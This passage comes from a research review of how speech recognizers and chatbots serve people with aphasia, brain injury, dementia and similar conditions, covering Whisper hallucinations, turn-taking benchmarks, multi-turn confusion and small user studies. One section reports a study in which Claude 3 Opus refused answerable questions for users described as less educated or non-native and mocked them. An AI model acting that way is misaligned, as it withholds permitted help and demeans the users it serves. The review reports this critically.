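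Later versions still have this fault. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) played 42 clips of room tone, the faint background sound of an empty room, to Whisper large-v3. The model produced words for 26 of them and at least a punctuation mark for all 42. More accurate recognizers exist, but people download large-v3 about 4.6 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and other developers train their own systems on Whisper's transcripts.

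### Repairing the recognizer

One approach is to train Whisper to transcribe exactly what is in the audio. In *CrisperWhisper*, Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag (2024) noticed that Whisper's vocabulary attaches most spaces to the front of words, so a pause is timed as part of the next word. They made the space a separate token, which gives a pause its own place in the transcript. They then trained the model further on speech with transcribed fillers and on some clips of pure noise with blank transcripts.

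The team tested CrisperWhisper on the recordings for which Koenecke and colleagues had found Whisper inventing text. It invented no harmful text, though on 10 recordings it got stuck repeating itself. The repeated tokens were implausibly brief, so deleting every token shorter than 50 milliseconds removed them. This is good evidence that the known failures can be fixed, but weaker evidence that CrisperWhisper is safe, because the test used only recordings on which the original Whisper had failed, and a changed model could fail on different ones.

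Akinrintoyo and colleagues instead trained Whisper on 11.39 hours of dementia speech and called the result WhisperD. Most of the recordings were of people describing pictures or doing other language tasks, and the rest were of five people with dementia talking to a small robot. For speakers whose voices were not in the training data, the medium-sized model's word error rate fell from 39% to 24%. The share of fillers it transcribed correctly rose from 4% to 70%. But they had cut long silences out of the recordings before the test, so it does not show whether WhisperD invents text during a long pause. An error rate of 24% is also high for someone who wants to set a medication reminder.

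Another remedy is to train on recordings without speech, paired with blank transcripts. Zolkepli found that a Malaysian version of Whisper, after further training on such recordings alone, produced words for only 16.7% of the silent clips but also recovered fewer of the phrases people had spoken. It returned nothing for 58% of clips in which a word or phrase was repeated several times. A transcript could therefore leave out the speech of someone who perseverates, or who repeats a word while searching for the next one.

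Zolkepli's own solution was to collect phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching", and have a speech synthesizer say them aloud. He trained the model on both silence with blank transcripts and the spoken phrases with correct transcripts, so it had to learn the difference. The best version produced words for one of the 42 silent clips. It recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, up from 69.8% for the original model, and none of the versions trained this way dropped repeated speech in more than 0.6% of clips. But the best version still produced words for 47.8% of real-world recordings without any voice, and it became less accurate in other languages. Zolkepli's collection includes 187 aphasia clips, but he reports no separate results for them.

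Other researchers change the model's internal activity as it runs, without changing its training. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) recorded the decoder's activity on sounds such as car horns and barking dogs. They compared the activity on clips that led to invented text with the activity on clips that correctly led to none, and identified the main directions in which the two differed. Their program subtracts the part of the activity that lies in those directions as Whisper runs. This makes Whisper rate the clip as more likely to contain no speech, and an existing filter then discards the transcript.

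Across three sizes of Whisper, the share of clips of such sounds that produced invented text fell from 31.3% to 2.4% when the program always made the correction, and to 3.7% when it did so only for clips that Whisper already rated as possibly containing no speech. However, the filter also discarded some real speech. Even with the selective version, the loss reached 10% for one model on the harder of two sets of audiobook recordings. A simpler method, using separate software to cut out silent stretches before Whisper receives the audio, did nearly as well on the large model and discarded none of the audiobook speech. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, adjusted the encoder instead and reduced the large model's inventions on non-speech audio from 86.9% to 27.3%.

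People who record audiobooks speak clearly and steadily. A filter that rejects a few percent of their sentences might reject many more from someone with a weak or halting voice, and neither of these studies tested such speakers.

### Models that take in sound directly

Chatbots that process speech without transcribing it can in principle use information that a transcript loses, such as hesitation and tone. *VOCALBENCH-DF* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 of these models on 2,300 general-knowledge questions. A speech synthesizer read each question fluently and then with nine kinds of disruption. The score is the number of correct answers to disrupted questions divided by the number for fluent ones, so 0.76 means a model gave about three-quarters as many correct answers with disrupted speech.

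The table compares the speech models' average with one of those models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio, and with a two-step system in which Whisper transcribed the speech and GPT-4o answered the transcript.

| Disruption | Average of 22 speech models | GPT-4o-audio | Whisper, then GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated words or sounds | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Fillers | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Pauses | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
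| A different question first, then a correction | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Question first, then unrelated talk | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Unrelated talk first, then "let's start over" | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| White noise | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Background music | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Other people talking | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| All nine | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Human raters gave the disrupted recordings 0.97 when judging whether they could make out the meaning of a sample. This shows that the speech was intelligible, but the raters did not answer the questions, so it doesn't show that people would have answered 97% as many correctly.

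The two-step system did better than the average speech model largely because both of its parts were strong. Whisper removed much of the clutter, and GPT-4o could read the whole text and tell which question the speaker had settled on. Many of the speech models used small language models and answered the question the speaker had started with and then abandoned. But the speech model Kimi-Audio scored 0.98 overall, and GPT-4o-audio would have matched the human figure if its score had not collapsed in white noise, so the results do not show that a separate transcript is always better.

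Repeated sounds were much harder than repeated words. The speech models averaged 0.95 when whole words were repeated, 0.72 when only the first sound of a word was repeated ("ca-ca-capital"), and 0.65 when the repeated sound could be anywhere in the word. The two-step system also fell to 0.58 in the most severe version of this last condition. These repetitions only partly resemble stuttering, since people who stutter also stretch sounds or get stuck with no sound coming out. All the speech was synthetic, and even the longest pauses lasted less than a second.

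### Deciding when the speaker has finished

A real search for a word can take much longer. Suppose a woman with anomia says "Remind me to take my", falls silent for three seconds, and then says "tablets at eight". In this invented example, the system treats 0.7 seconds of silence as the end of a turn and needs one second to prepare a reply.

1. At 1.5 seconds she stops after "my", and the system begins timing the silence.
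2. At 2.2 seconds the silence reaches the limit. The system sends "Remind me to take my" to the language model.
3. At 3.2 seconds the chatbot begins to ask what she wants to take. She is still looking for the word.
4. At 4.5 seconds she finds it and says "tablets at eight" over the chatbot's voice. The system must now notice the interruption, stop talking and treat her words as a new message.

A good model could join the two halves, because the first is still in the conversation history. But she had to search for a word while the chatbot was talking to her. She might lose the word, or answer the chatbot's question and forget the time.

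A limit of 3.5 seconds would let her finish, but every reply, even to a "yes" or "no", would then start 4.5 seconds after her last word. The longer wait also adds three seconds of silence, which a recognizer like Whisper may transcribe as words nobody said unless other software removes the silence first. Some transcription services also have their own time limit. Mei and colleagues had to switch to a different Microsoft setting because the default one stopped transcribing when speakers with aphasia paused.

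Newer systems also use the words to judge whether the speaker has finished. "Remind me to take my" is incomplete, so the system waits. This helps less if she pauses after "tablets", where the sentence could end. It may also work poorly for people whose sentences seldom sound complete, such as the man who says "Mother drive hospital", because their grammar is a poor guide to whether more is coming.

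*TURNBENCH* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 116 recorded conversations. A system got credit for detecting the end of a turn if it responded within three seconds. Responding while the speaker was only pausing counted as a false alarm. Five of the systems show the range of results.

| System | Ends of turns detected | Pauses mistaken for the end | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
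| OpenAI Realtime, timing silence only | 95.5% | 52.5% | 0.28 seconds |
| OpenAI Realtime, also using the words | 30.3% | 1.8% | 0.79 seconds |
| VAP, a research model that predicts who will speak next | 84.5% | 5.5% | 0.37 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1.23 seconds |
| Moshi, an open model | 23.3% | 4.4% | 0.70 seconds |

OpenAI's two settings show the trade-off most clearly. The faster setting interrupted speakers during about half of their pauses. The slower one almost never did, but it usually missed the three-second deadline for responding when they had actually finished. The benchmark counts this as a failure, although a person who needs time might well prefer the slower setting.

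Gemini's low rate of false alarms is weak evidence of how it would handle a three-second pause. Jiang and colleagues scored Gemini from the moment its voice began, typically 1.2 seconds after the speaker stopped. The typical pause within a turn lasted about half a second, so most speakers had resumed before Gemini could have interrupted.

*FLEXI* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test of pauses, allowing extra time for each model's usual delay so that it also caught late replies triggered by a pause. Gemini 2.5 Flash Live took over in 83.5% of pauses, and three open models in 55.0 to 93.7%. VITA-1.5, one of the open models, took over in 91.6% of pauses despite taking almost five seconds to answer. When a user interrupted, Gemini stopped talking 93.5% of the time, but the open models did so only 23 to 54% of the time. In the example above, an open model would therefore often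 have kept talking over "tablets at eight".

Neither TurnBench nor FLEXI reports including any disabled speakers. TurnBench uses studio recordings of 106 voice actors, and FLEXI uses synthetic voices, so neither shows how often a current voice assistant cuts off a person with aphasia, dementia or a stutter. If users pressed a button when they finished speaking, the assistant wouldn't have to guess whether they were done, at least with people who can remember to press it.

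## What happens when a message is rambling, out of order or spread over many turns?

The evidence on this question is indirect. Researchers have altered written prompts, or had one language model play the user while they tested another, but they have not sampled people with brain injury or ADHD. Their studies can show how fragments, digressions and hesitant wording affect a model's answers, but not how often disabled users get worse answers as a result.

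### One request, told two ways

Suppose a man needs help replying to a letter about his benefits. In this invented example, he could put everything in one paragraph:

> The benefits office is reviewing my claim and needs my payslips by the 14th. I posted them last week, but the letter says they haven't arrived. Please write a short reply that explains this and asks whether I should send copies.

If he has a brain injury, he might instead send five messages as the details come to mind. The table pairs each message with a guess a model could plausibly make when it receives that message.

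| Message | Plausible guess at that point |
|---|---|
| "can you write to the benefits people, they're stopping my money" | He wants to appeal against a decision to end his benefit. |
| "the 14th. my sister would drive me but her car's in the garage, gearbox again" | He has an appointment on the 14th and can't get there. |
| "I sent them last week" | He has already returned some forms. |
| "not stopping it. checking it" | The office is only reviewing the benefit, so there is nothing to appeal against. |
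| "the payslips. letter says they haven't got them. do I send copies" | He wants to say that he posted his payslips and ask whether to send copies. |

By the fifth message, a model has nearly everything the paragraph contained, but chatbots usually reply to every message. If the model drafts an appeal after the first message and adds the transport problem after the second, the correction in the fourth shows that the whole letter is wrong. Changing "stopping" to "reviewing" would leave a letter that contests a decision nobody has made, asks to move an appointment that doesn't exist, and doesn't provide the payslips the office is waiting for.

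Even someone who has read all the messages can't be sure what happens on the 14th. It is probably the deadline, but a careful helper would check, perhaps by asking for a photo of the letter.

### Why models don't recover from an early guess

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations like this on a large scale in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 complete instructions from existing tests, covering programming, database searches, software commands, school mathematics, table captions and summaries. They used a language model to help split each instruction into pieces that together contained the same information.

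In one of the mathematics problems, Jay is making snowballs, and the question, which comes first, is how long he will take to be ready for a snowball fight. Later pieces add that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it receives the detail about melting will get three hours. The correct answer is five hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

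GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn, choosing whichever fit the conversation best. The tested model could answer, ask a question or respond in any other way. The conversation ended when the model got the right answer or the pieces ran out. The researchers tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran each instruction ten times.

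The paper summarizes the result as a fall from 90% with the full instruction to 65% with the pieces, but its table of scores shows a steeper fall. Across all models and tasks, the scores average about 67 out of 100 with the full instruction and 40 with the pieces, and the paper puts the average loss at 39%. The wording of the pieces was not the main problem, because the models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces at once as a bulleted list.

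Laban and colleagues also defined a model's aptitude as its 90th-percentile score over the ten runs of the same instruction, and its unreliability as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. When the instruction came in pieces, aptitude fell by an average of 16%, but unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could often still do the task, but success on any given run depended largely on chance.

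Early mistakes persist because the model rereads the conversation before each reply, including its wrong answer and the assumptions behind it. Laban and colleagues found that models proposed full solutions before they had enough information, then relied too heavily on those solutions when more information arrived. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages, and the correction in the benefits example falls between them.

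Long replies made the problem worse because they contained more assumptions. This may be why o3 and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models that work through a problem before they answer, did no better than the others. Their replies were a third longer on average.

In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the researchers split 31 complex instructions into two to eight pieces, and both models became much less reliable even with just two. But translations did not get worse when the text arrived a couple of sentences at a time, because the models could translate each part separately. Someone who asks several unrelated questions in a row should therefore be less likely to get unreliable answers than someone who builds up a single request.

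Simple remedies helped only a little. When the simulated user repeated all the earlier pieces at every turn, GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks rose from 59.1% to 65.3%, still far below the 93.0% it scored with full instructions. In the 2026 version of their paper, Laban and colleagues report that a system prompt warning the model to expect an incomplete request added only about 1%. They advise users to have the chatbot consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation, so that the model has the facts but none of its earlier wrong answers.

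### Is the model incapable, or has it misunderstood?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the idea that models are simply unreliable in long conversations. They divide success into two parts, understanding what the user wants and carrying it out:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

The sum runs over everything the user might intend. The first factor is the chance that the model gives a certain reply for a particular intent, and the second is the weight it gives that intent after reading the conversation. In the benefits example, a model could write either an appeal or a query about payslips well, but it fails because it puts too much weight on the appeal.

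Liu, Zhu and colleagues consider early guesses a reasonable product of training, which rewards helpful answers and often penalizes evasive ones. When it has little information, the model assumes what an average user would want. They also object that Laban's simulated user supplies the next piece of information without ever correcting a wrong assumption, which the model may take as approval of its last answer.

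The researchers tested their account by putting a second language model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator rewrites the conversation as one complete request, and the assistant sees only that request. To guide the mediator, they gave another model examples of failed conversations, each paired with the full instruction that had worked, and had it derive general rules. The rules included taking facts only from the user, putting events in order and ending with the original question. The table shows the average scores on four tasks with right or wrong answers.

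| Model | Full instruction | In pieces | In pieces, then rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

(The paper gives 92.7% for GPT-5.2 with full instructions, but its four task scores average 91.1%.)

Rewriting recovered more than half of the loss for each model. Forgetting seems to have been a minor cause of the loss, since a memory system that retrieved earlier details raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%. These results support the view that the models could do the tasks but misread the requests.

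These results don't support the paper's further claim that better training alone can't close the gap because the user has left out necessary information. The user had supplied everything by the end of each simulated conversation, and the mediator could not have recovered so much otherwise. *Found in Conversation*, a May 2026 paper, also shows that training can help a great deal. Models were trained to hold back during the early turns and then answer as they would have answered the full instruction. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on split instructions rose from 44.7% to 71.7%.

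The mediator experiment also doesn't show that a system can adapt to one person's way of talking, because all the failed conversations came from the same kind of simulated user. A mediator could also guess wrong about what the man with the benefits letter meant, and he would not see the mistake. If it changed "the 14th" to "my appointment on the 14th", the assistant would receive the guess as a fact.

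In February 2026 Laban's team repeated the test with newer models, from GPT-5 onward, and the average loss fell from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming. Developers have since released stronger models, so the current loss may be smaller.

### Does the order matter?

These experiments tell us more about messages split over several turns than about disordered ones. In Laban's experiments, the first piece always stated the overall request, and the pieces had to make sense in any order. Liu, Zhu and colleagues put the pieces in a logical sequence and performance still dropped sharply, so disorder can't be the main cause.

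Real fragments often depend on one another. In the benefits example, "I sent them last week" comes two messages before "the payslips", so a reader has to go back to work out what "them" means. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) points out that the original test avoids this problem. The paper's own questions require several linked steps, but the researchers ordered the pieces so that phrases such as "that person" always refer to someone already mentioned. This suits their purpose but leaves out the case where the explanation comes last.

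The benchmark in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) comes closer, because it reveals the pieces in random order and labels every turn by whether the model has enough information to answer. In about a fifth of the conversations, all the necessary information arrives early, so a model can't succeed just by waiting for the end. Eight people checked the conversations and found that many lists of necessary facts included details that only confirmed what anyone would assume. After repairs, 423 of the 504 conversations remained. A chatbot also has to tell necessary facts from such details, so it should ask the man about the 14th but not about the color of the envelope.

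### When everything comes in one message

Some people send one long message instead. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (Mama, Sheri and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of rambling symptom descriptions. A language model wrote clear, moderately untidy and very untidy versions of each description, producing 3,600 sets. In one example, the correct diagnosis is psoriasis, and the patient in the clear version reports sensitive skin and dents in the nails. In the very untidy version, the patient digresses about the garden, a scarf and a cat called Whiskers, and twice loses track of what they were saying.

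The researchers trained three models on clear descriptions and then tested them on all three kinds.

| Description | BERT | ClinicalBERT | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 98.3% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Moderately untidy | 86.7% | 83.8% | 92.5% |
| Very untidy | 79.2% | 86.2% | 87.1% |

All three did worse on untidy descriptions, but they are small models from before the chatbot era, and the researchers had trained them only on clear text. The untidy versions also change the content. For example, the patient with psoriasis now mentions hives, terrible itching and a high pollen count, which could suggest an allergy. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from misleading details rather than rambling.

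Smaller changes to a message can also alter medical advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited health questions from Reddit and from a synthetic set of cancer cases, while trying to keep the medical facts intact. For example, they added typos or extra spaces, or had a language model make the wording more uncertain or more colorful. GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med answered the questions. Another model then recorded whether each answer recommended self-care at home, a visit to a clinician, or a test or referral.

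Models often give different answers to the same question, so the researchers also reran the unedited messages and subtracted that variation. The table shows the remaining effect on self-care advice, in percentage points. The last column covers only cases where the model switched to recommending self-care although clinicians had judged that the patient needed more.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Switched wrongly to self-care |
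|---|---|---|
| More colorful wording | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| More uncertain wording | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |

Overall accuracy did not change, so other answers must have improved, but that doesn't help a patient whom the model wrongly tells to stay at home. The typos reasonably approximate one feature of writing with aphasia or dyslexia, though real misspellings may follow patterns that random ones don't.

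In a separate test, typos lowered the models' accuracy at diagnosing cases by about 7 percentage points. Gourabathina and colleagues found that, averaged over all the kinds of edits, accuracy fell by 7.5 points when the model received the case as a single text and by 7.6 when it received the case over several turns. These figures don't support their claim that such problems are worse in conversation.

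*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from 36 medical students and four language models on the same cases. Altered versions of the cases included hedges such as "sort of" and "maybe", or exclamations such as "wow". The researchers conclude that these changes affected the models more than the students, whom the paper calls clinicians.

The comparison is doubtful, though, because it relies on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original message predicts the answer to the altered one. A model that always answered "no" to self-care, before and after the change, would be perfectly consistent but would score zero, because there would be no variation to predict. The tested models almost never recommended self-care and nearly always recommended tests or other resources, so their scores may understate how consistent they were.

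In MedPerturb, the students recommended self-care over 30% more often, and tests and other resources 20% less often, when they read GPT-4's summary of a simulated conversation than when they read the original case. The models' recommendations barely changed. The summaries may have left out or played down something important, so software that rewrites a rambling message for a doctor could affect the patient's care even if the result reads well.

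Blunt wording can also affect a model's answers. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that GPT-4o coped fairly well with missing details but was easily swayed when a prompt stated someone's opinion as definite. The paper recommends hedged language for GPT-4o, but hedging was one of the changes that shifted advice in *The Medium is the Message*. Users can't be expected to find a tone that suits every model, especially if they have trouble adjusting their tone.

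More recent models remain sensitive to phrasing. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same clinical trial reports and asked about each treatment in positive and negative terms. The two answers reached the same conclusion 72.0% of the time. When the models answered the positive question twice, their conclusions matched 76.2% of the time, so most of the inconsistency did not come from the wording. The effect of positive or negative wording was no greater in plain language than in technical language. This is mildly reassuring for people who use everyday words, but the plain questions were complete and grammatical.

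### When the user seems less educated or less fluent

A person who writes in fragments may also come across as uneducated or as a learner of English. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested how such impressions affect answers from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. They put a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions and varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin.

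All three models answered questions about common misconceptions less accurately for users with little education and for non-native speakers than when given no user biography. The differences were smaller on science questions, and GPT-4's were not statistically significant. Accuracy dropped most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

Claude also refused to answer these users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it had no user biography. It told one of them that a question seemed to be outside their experience in their "small village", although it answered the same question for others. The researchers found condescending or mocking language, including imitations of broken English, in 43.7% of its refusals to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users.

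These results show that a model can withhold an answer it is able to give because of information about the user. However, that information came from a biography, not from the way the user phrased the question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies were stereotyped and the setup unusual, though chatbots that remember personal details could create similar conditions. They published the final version in March 2026, but the models date from 2023 and 2024.

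The evidence on dialect is less direct. Gourabathina and colleagues cite earlier research which found that language models associate African American English with racial stereotypes. That finding gives reason to suspect that speakers of the dialect get worse answers, but it doesn't measure the quality of those answers. Yun and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kearney and others in which indirect clues to a patient's race changed the medical advice that models gave.

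### What carries over to disabled users

When a request arrives in pieces, a model's early guess should have the same effect for users with cognitive or communication disabilities as for anyone else, because the model receives the same text whether the user has aphasia, is typing on a bus or hasn't yet decided what to ask. People who can produce only a few words at a time are less able to avoid the problem, since they can't easily put everything in one message.

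The results are more encouraging for someone with ADHD who sends one long message with thoughts in the order they came. When an instruction was split into a list of pieces, models did nearly as well as with the original, provided they got the whole list at once. But the lists contained no tangents or abandoned ideas, so the finding is stronger evidence for sending everything together than for models' ability to handle rambling.

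Laban's simulated user never objects to a wrong answer, so it represents most people poorly, but it may better represent someone who doesn't notice the mistake, is too tired to argue or can't find the words to explain it. A user who says "no, not an appeal" could get a much better result than the simulated user if the model then abandons its draft. The standard advice to gather the facts and start again requires memory and planning, which brain injury often impairs. The chatbot could instead offer a short summary and ask whether it is right, although some users would need help to check it.

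The percentages can't be applied directly to conversations with disabled users, because most of the multi-turn tasks involved programming, databases or mathematics, and each simulated user eventually gave all the necessary facts without contradictions. The fragments contained no paraphasias or perseveration, and no simulated user gave up halfway. Laban and colleagues think real conversations would probably go worse than their simulations. That is plausible for disabled users, but a person can also do things the simulated user couldn't, such as sending a photo of a letter or asking a sister to read the reply.

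The findings on education and fluency apply least to people with cognitive and communication disabilities, but they raise the question of whether a model that treats fragments as a sign of little education will simplify or withhold its answer. To find out, researchers would have to give models real messages from people with aphasia or brain injury, along with clearly worded versions that those people had approved, and compare the answers.

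## What do people with brain injury, aphasia or other cognitive impairments report?

Interviews and home trials can show which features disabled people keep using and what makes them give up, which simulated users can't. Participants valued reminders, help with finding words, and being able to ask for things without working through menus. They complained about interruptions, long or complicated text, and software that handed their decisions to somebody else. The studies are small, two follow a single person, and only three examined tools that use large language models. The others concern older voice assistants, web search and imagined future services, so they are better evidence of what people need than of what current chatbots can do.

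### Reminders, notes and routines

For *Investigating the Day-to-Day Experiences of Users with Traumatic Brain Injury* (2023), Hu, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues gave nine adults an Amazon Echo Dot, a small speaker that runs the voice assistant Alexa, to use at home for four weeks. All nine reported having had a moderate to severe brain injury at least a year earlier. The researchers interviewed them every week and analyzed the device's logs. At that time, Alexa mostly recognized fixed types of requests and did not rely on a large language model.

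The study lists 14 activities related to the injuries, in four groups: mental health, cognitive activities, healthcare and rehabilitation, and daily routines. Participants calmed themselves with music and meditation, played trivia games as mental exercise, cooked with timers and shopping lists, and set reminders to take medicine. The list also includes uses that participants only wished for. One woman wanted summaries of audiobook chapters because she used to lose track of the characters. A man who had lost his sense of smell and couldn't tell when something was burning wanted Alexa to ask him every evening if he had turned off the stove.

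One participant used Alexa's notes as a substitute memory, saving the meanings of difficult words and the start times of activities. This worked with one note, but once there were several, Alexa read them out one after another, and the participant could delete them only in a phone app. The same person asked Alexa to remember that they had just taken a sleeping pill, but gave up after Alexa twice asked when it should remind them. The reminder feature was for future tasks, but someone with a poor memory also needs a record of what they have already done, so that they don't take a second pill, for example.

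Another participant liked the idea of telling Alexa about depressing thoughts before seeing a therapist, but feared that once they had said the thoughts aloud they would forget to tell the therapist.

Spoken reminders seem to have worked very well for an Italian-speaking woman with Down syndrome, whom Senette (2026) followed for nine months in *Interacting with Alexa*. She also used the older kind of Alexa, and had given up on a tablet because she found its menus and icons too hard. She carried out the task after 1,280 of Alexa's 1,350 reminders (95%), and took her medicine after all 270 medication reminders. When a caregiver reminded her, she had taken it about half the time, though that figure is an estimate. One person's response can't show how well reminders would work for others, but nine months is long enough to rule out novelty alone as the explanation.

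### Who adapts to whom?

Several people with brain injury had trouble with the timing of conversations with Alexa because of the endpointing problem described earlier. One woman wanted it to give her a second to think and then offer to let her finish her sentence. Alexa also missed corrections. When asked how things were, one participant answered "Pretty good. Actually, terrible, to be honest", and Alexa replied "Awesome!" A current language model would probably respond better to that answer if the software let the person finish it.

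Participants often blamed themselves when Alexa failed. One suspected "user error", and another thought they might have asked the wrong way. A third wondered whether they had made a mistake because of the brain injury or because they were "flawed". People who think this way are unlikely to report a fault. The nine participants gave Alexa an average of 81.7 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, and only one said they would stop using it. A developer could tell little from these results alone about how often the conversations broke down.

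The woman with Down syndrome gradually learned how to talk to Alexa. The share of commands she had to repeat after a failure fell from about 20% to less than 10%. She found that "Alessa" was close enough to wake the device, and that she could stop the music by saying "basta", a word she used every day, instead of "stop". She found no substitute for "notification", and commands that needed the word often failed. Nearly half of her two-word commands failed, which is discouraging for people who can manage only two words at a time.

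As her confidence grew, she also ran into a new problem. After asking what was on television that evening, she might ask why a certain program wasn't listed. Alexa treated this as a separate request and said it didn't understand. This hadn't happened early on, when she gave only single commands, so a trial of a few weeks could easily have missed it. Senette expects assistants that use language models, such as Amazon's newer Alexa+, to follow such conversations better, but there is still little evidence from people with Down syndrome.

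She also came to treat the device as company, calling it "my Alexa", wishing it goodnight, and worrying that relatives who used it would change its preferences. Some of the participants with brain injury did not want this kind of attachment. Two worried about relying on Alexa too much, and one, who had become more sensitive to deception since the injury, disliked that it was made to sound human. People with similar disabilities may therefore differ in whether they like a chatbot's friendly manner.

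### Finding information with aphasia

In *The Internet is Hard. Is Words*, Kladouchou, Makri and colleagues (2025) watched 12 people with mild or moderate aphasia search with Google. Each looked for stories about heroic people and then for information on a topic they chose. A speech therapist helped them express themselves when they got stuck but did not suggest what to search for.

All 12 had difficulty putting a query together, and almost all had trouble with spelling. Voice input didn't always help, since it turned "Horatio Nelson" into "Where is your Nelson?" One man couldn't remember the make of a motorcycle he used to own. He searched for British motorbikes, chose "1950s" from Google's suggestions, then remembered that the bike had an axle where others had a chain, and found it by adding that detail. A chatbot might have helped him find it faster, because he was describing something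 he couldn't name, and ChatGPT handled such descriptions well in Purohit's small test.

Google's suggestions helped because recognizing a word is easier than recalling it. One woman avoided typing by clicking through a shop's categories, from pet supplies to dog supplies to grooming. A chatbot that opens with an empty box lacks this kind of help unless it also offers words, topics or pictures to choose from.

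Participants found it even harder to judge whether the results were useful. Seven skipped large blocks of text and read only headings, single words or short extracts. One woman searched only for images because, she said, "the internet is hard. Is words." A man said he remembered pictures but words disappeared. With a chatbot's single answer, people don't have to compare ten links, but an answer made up only of paragraphs can be less accessible than a traditional results page. Kladouchou and colleagues think language models could help people write queries and simplify what they find, but warn that the models could also reduce users' autonomy by producing text that doesn't suit how those users communicate.

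Some evidence comes from stroke survivors, though stroke does not always cause aphasia. In *How Do Stroke Survivors Use and Evaluate Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 11 survivors to think aloud while looking up health information with three Chinese systems, DouBao, DeepSeek and AQ. When the researchers set the question, participants mostly checked whether the answer was right. When participants asked about their own health, they added details about themselves as the conversation went on.

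If Laban's results carry over to such conversations, a stroke survivor who first mentions a relevant illness in the fourth message may get advice still based on the first. Participants had some protection because they judged the advice against their own condition and its possible risks, and family members took part. Participants rated the information highly, though slightly lower than the researchers did. Whether they acted on it depended on whether it fitted their abilities and circumstances. For example, advice to walk more, even if correct, doesn't help someone who can't manage the stairs outside their home.

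### Writing a life story with ChatGPT

Allen and colleagues studied the writing of a 75-year-old man who wanted to write his autobiography. He had had a stroke eight years earlier and had moderate conduction aphasia, a fluent type. In each of ten weekly sessions, he wrote for 25 minutes without ChatGPT and then for 25 minutes with it. He chose instructions for ChatGPT from a flow chart, and a student clinician prompted him and showed him what to do.

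The table compares the first five sessions with the last five. The error totals combine all the categories the clinicians counted, including awkward wording.

| Measure | Without ChatGPT, first five | Without ChatGPT, last five | With ChatGPT, first five | With ChatGPT, last five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 36 | 9 | 17 | 32 |
| Complex or compound sentences | 13 | 5 | 14 | 22 |
| Average words per sentence | 10 | 13 | 35 | 22 |
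| Errors | 70 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Errors per sentence | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Allen and colleagues report that he made fewer errors even when he wrote without ChatGPT, and suggest that his language may have improved. But he was writing only a quarter as many sentences. His errors per sentence rose slightly, while his errors per word fell slightly because his sentences were longer. He made fewer verb errors and more punctuation errors, and still used about one wrong word for every two sentences. They also mention a small increase in complex sentences, whose share of the total grew although their number fell from 13 to 5. These results are not good evidence that his unaided writing got better or worse.

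The near absence of errors with ChatGPT mostly shows that it writes grammatical English. The man complained in three sessions that its sentences were long and complicated, and came to prefer the plain instruction "edit the following". Over the ten sessions he became slightly more confident about writing and editing, but slightly more frustrated and slightly less confident about using the tool.

He still got his book, though, and proudly gave printed copies to friends and family, which may matter more to him than any of the figures in the table. A year later he was using ChatGPT, with a clinician's help, to write song lyrics and make images, but not to edit his emails or social media posts. He had been a software engineer and already used ChatGPT before the study, so someone with less experience might need even more help.

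### Safety against autonomy

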